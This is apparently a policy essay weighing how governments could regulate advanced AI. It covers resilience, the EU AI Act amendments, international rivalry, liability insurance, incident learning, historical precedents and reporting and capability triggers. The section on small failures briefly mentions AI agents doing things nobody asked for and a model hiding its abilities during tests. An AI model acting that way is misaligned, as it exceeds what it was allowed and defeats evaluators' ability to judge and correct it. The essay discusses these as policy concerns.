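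Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than treating it as a separate, superintelligent species. They expected its economic effects to come slowly because organisations take time to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Bommasani, they give more weight to rapid progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors. They doubt that this has gone far, because expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their tests.

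AI as Normal Technology concedes that slow adoption gives little protection against misuse. A hospital may take years to start using an AI system, but an attacker can start immediately. It proposes making society harder to damage. Its *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) warns that if governments don't invest heavily in resilience, they will be forced into measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

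That warning is an argument for acting early. Most resilience work is the kind of prevention that won American presidents no votes, so it faces political obstacles at least as strong as those facing rules for AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor partly recognise this when they blame a rigid federal government for the lack of investment in resilience.

In 2024, Adam Thierer, who doubts that lawmakers can keep pace with technology, proposed a "learning period" during which states would not add AI rules. The proposal makes sense if experience is likely to show which rules are needed. But if the freeze also blocked reporting requirements, legislators would have much less information to learn from.

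The EU's AI Act shows that rules aimed at the wrong target can burden companies, but also that legislators can correct them quickly. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The Indian Express' *What India can learn from EU's AI reset* (2026) treats them as an admission that AI changes faster than laws normally can, and adds that large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than start-ups can. The EU postponed the troublesome duties before companies had to meet them. Companies had already spent money preparing, but the EU acted much faster than the United States, which took decades to revise its law on toxic chemicals.

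### Rivals abroad

If American companies slow down and others do not, the most dangerous models may come from developers who care less about safety. Broughel warns that a pause could give rogue states and terrorists the upper hand. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* (2026) notes that China is the only country besides the United States with frontier capability, and that people across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use its open-weight models. No American or European law governs what those users do.

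This weakens one of the main arguments for precaution. Tokson and his co-authors, like Sunstein, favour the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, but that rule doesn't clearly support or oppose a pause if either choice could lead to the worst outcome.

The objection has less force against milder rules. A duty to report incidents barely slows a company down, and a duty to protect models from theft would help it stay ahead. A laboratory accident may harm the country's own people and networks first, so a country that prevents one keeps much of the benefit, unlike a country that cuts carbon emissions. China also regulates AI tightly at home, through registration and labelling rules, so Chinese companies would still face limits if the United States restrained its own.

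A treaty would deal with the problem better but could take too long. According to the same article, a United Nations group on cyber conflict first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. In 2026, twenty countries and the EU called for keeping AI under human control, but the United States, China and India did not sign. The American and Chinese governments have made a modest start by agreeing on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

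### Lawsuits and insurance

Another argument against new statutes is that existing ones already apply. In *Slippery slop* (2026), Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, notes that companies can be liable for defective products, negligence and unfair business practices, and that several judges have let lawsuits against AI companies go ahead. But she still thinks Congress must legislate, and would consider compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. She distrusts self-regulation, including the voluntary safety pledges that AI companies made at the White House in autumn 2026, because Meta's earlier efforts to police itself seemed designed to keep regulators away.

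Lawsuits work poorly for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $300 million to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. This would prevent $1 billion in expected damage but reduce the company's expected liability by only $100 million, so the company would save money by doing nothing.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers liable, up to a cap, for AI catastrophes and near misses even if they were not negligent, and requiring them to insure against that liability. The proposal is based on the American nuclear power industry, where insurers' engineers inspect reactors and a mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join a body that sets safety standards and shares warnings. That body once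 helped get a utility's chief executive dismissed by taking its warnings to the board. Trout also expects insurance to correct a bias in the market, since the developers who race furthest ahead may be those who most underestimate the danger.

The nuclear law is an unusual precedent for early legislation. Congress passed it in 1957, before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, but largely to help the industry by limiting companies' liability. The present limit is about $16 billion per accident. Trout suggests that a cap for AI companies could be much higher, but that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would mainly make them reduce their activity rather than take more care.

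The obvious difficulty with insurance is pricing it. If the yearly chance of a $200 billion loss is 0.1%, a fair premium is $200 million. If nobody knows whether the chance is 0.01% or 1%, the fair premium could be from $20 million to $2 billion. Critics such as the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Insured companies may also take less care because the insurer will pay for losses.

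Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts much of this. A broad insurance requirement that companies could satisfy with cheap policies might make things worse. Trout prefers a narrow one that covers only catastrophic losses, with a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and a ban on each company insuring itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. A joint insurer would have a strong reason to study the danger, but the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it, which is one reason to treat insurance as an addition to public regulation, as Trout does.

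### Learning from small failures

An engineered pandemic might give no warning, whereas AI systems misbehave frequently. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September 2026, companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for. These episodes provide much more information than biologists had in 1974, and that supports waiting to see which failures matter.

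Companies do seem to respond. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that the increase sped up after the Hugging Face breach. But in this case the company that learned was the one that caused the problem. Parekh thinks governments have mostly debated, drafted and waited.

As with laboratory accidents, small failures help predict large ones only when both have the same causes. Engineers who study a thousand cases of AI agents deleting the wrong file may learn how to prevent that error but very little about a model that hides its abilities during tests. Developers also tend to correct the failures they see, so fewer incidents could mean that models are safer or that the remaining problems are harder to notice.

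### AI beside the older cases

| | Finance | Climate | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early signs of harm | Earlier crises | Measured warming | Ozone hole by 1985 | None | Many small incidents |
| Speed of change | Years of build-up, then days | Decades | Decades | New methods within years | New models within months |
| Reversibility | Mostly recoverable, at great cost | Lasts for centuries | Recovers over decades | Escaped organisms might spread | Hosted models can be shut down; published ones cannot be recalled |
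| Who must comply | Thousands of banks | Most of the economy | A small number of producers at first | Few laboratories, mostly publicly funded | A few frontier developers, then those who copy them |
| Substitutes | Few for ordinary lending | Many, but costly to install everywhere | Available within years | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | No proven safe equivalent |
| Industry view of rules | Mostly opposed | Mostly opposed, later divided | Came to support a treaty | Wanted a law, then fought it | Divided |

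AI is most like the ozone problem in the number of companies involved and their divided interests. In both cases, some companies supported broader rules because they disliked narrower ones. The important difference is that a refrigerator works as well with a substitute gas, while nobody knows how to build an AI model that is as useful to biologists as current ones but useless to someone making a weapon.

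The comparison with finance fits better here, because the danger comes from the same activity that makes the product valuable. It also suggests that AI companies could get a law loosened in years without a crisis by promising faster growth, as banks did by promising cheaper credit.

Recombinant DNA is the best precedent for people who want to wait, since the danger turned out to be much smaller than scientists had feared. It is less reassuring for AI for two reasons. First, several of the biologists who raised the alarm soon became less worried, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who began as sceptics of AI risk, have come to take rapid progress more seriously, although they still oppose drastic rules. Second, the DNA experiments stayed much the same while evidence of their safety accumulated. Each new AI model can do things that earlier ones could not, so the safety record of past models is weaker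 evidence about future ones.

Governments controlled most recombinant DNA research through conditions on grants. They cannot control frontier AI this way because private investors pay for it, so they will usually need a statute.

### Reporting duties and rules that tighten

People on both sides can accept some form of reporting. OpenAI says the law should require laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Broughel prefers information requirements to stricter controls, but warns that intrusive audits can be a burden and expose trade secrets. Tokson would presumably find reporting alone too weak, since he called California's vetoed 2024 bill, which went much further, only a small step in the right direction.

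Voluntary disclosure has limits. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside researchers unusual access, but then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Its reason was that the information could help other developers. That is plausible, and withholding it may even be good for safety. A law could require companies to give the full evidence to a regulator in confidence and a summary to the public.

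Legislatures could also use triggers that automatically tighten rules as evidence of danger grows. Tokson objects to flexible, wait-and-see policies because the evidence may come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue that no threshold of capability leads to sudden effects, which would make any single trigger arbitrary.

Finding something to measure is difficult too. Computing power is easy to count, but developers keep learning to do more with less of it. In November OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model needs *b* bits of information to encode a passage of *n* tokens, the pieces into which it divides text, then

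perplexity = 2^(*b*/*n*),

and a lower figure means better prediction. Suppose two models each need 300 bits for the same passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. Their scores are 8 and 4, although they predict the passage equally well. A law would have to specify a common unit, such as bits per character, as well as the text to use.

Perplexity also does not reflect improvements made after a model's initial training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers the measure useful but points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. A rule tied to perplexity alone would hardly have become stricter in that time.

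A law could instead use several measures and tighten its requirements when any one of them crosses its limit. Suppose each of three measures independently misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and gives a false alarm for a safe one 10% of the time. All three would miss a dangerous model only 2.7% of the time, but about 27% of safe models would set off at least one false alarm. That may be acceptable if an alarm only requires more tests, but it would be expensive if every alarm stopped a release.
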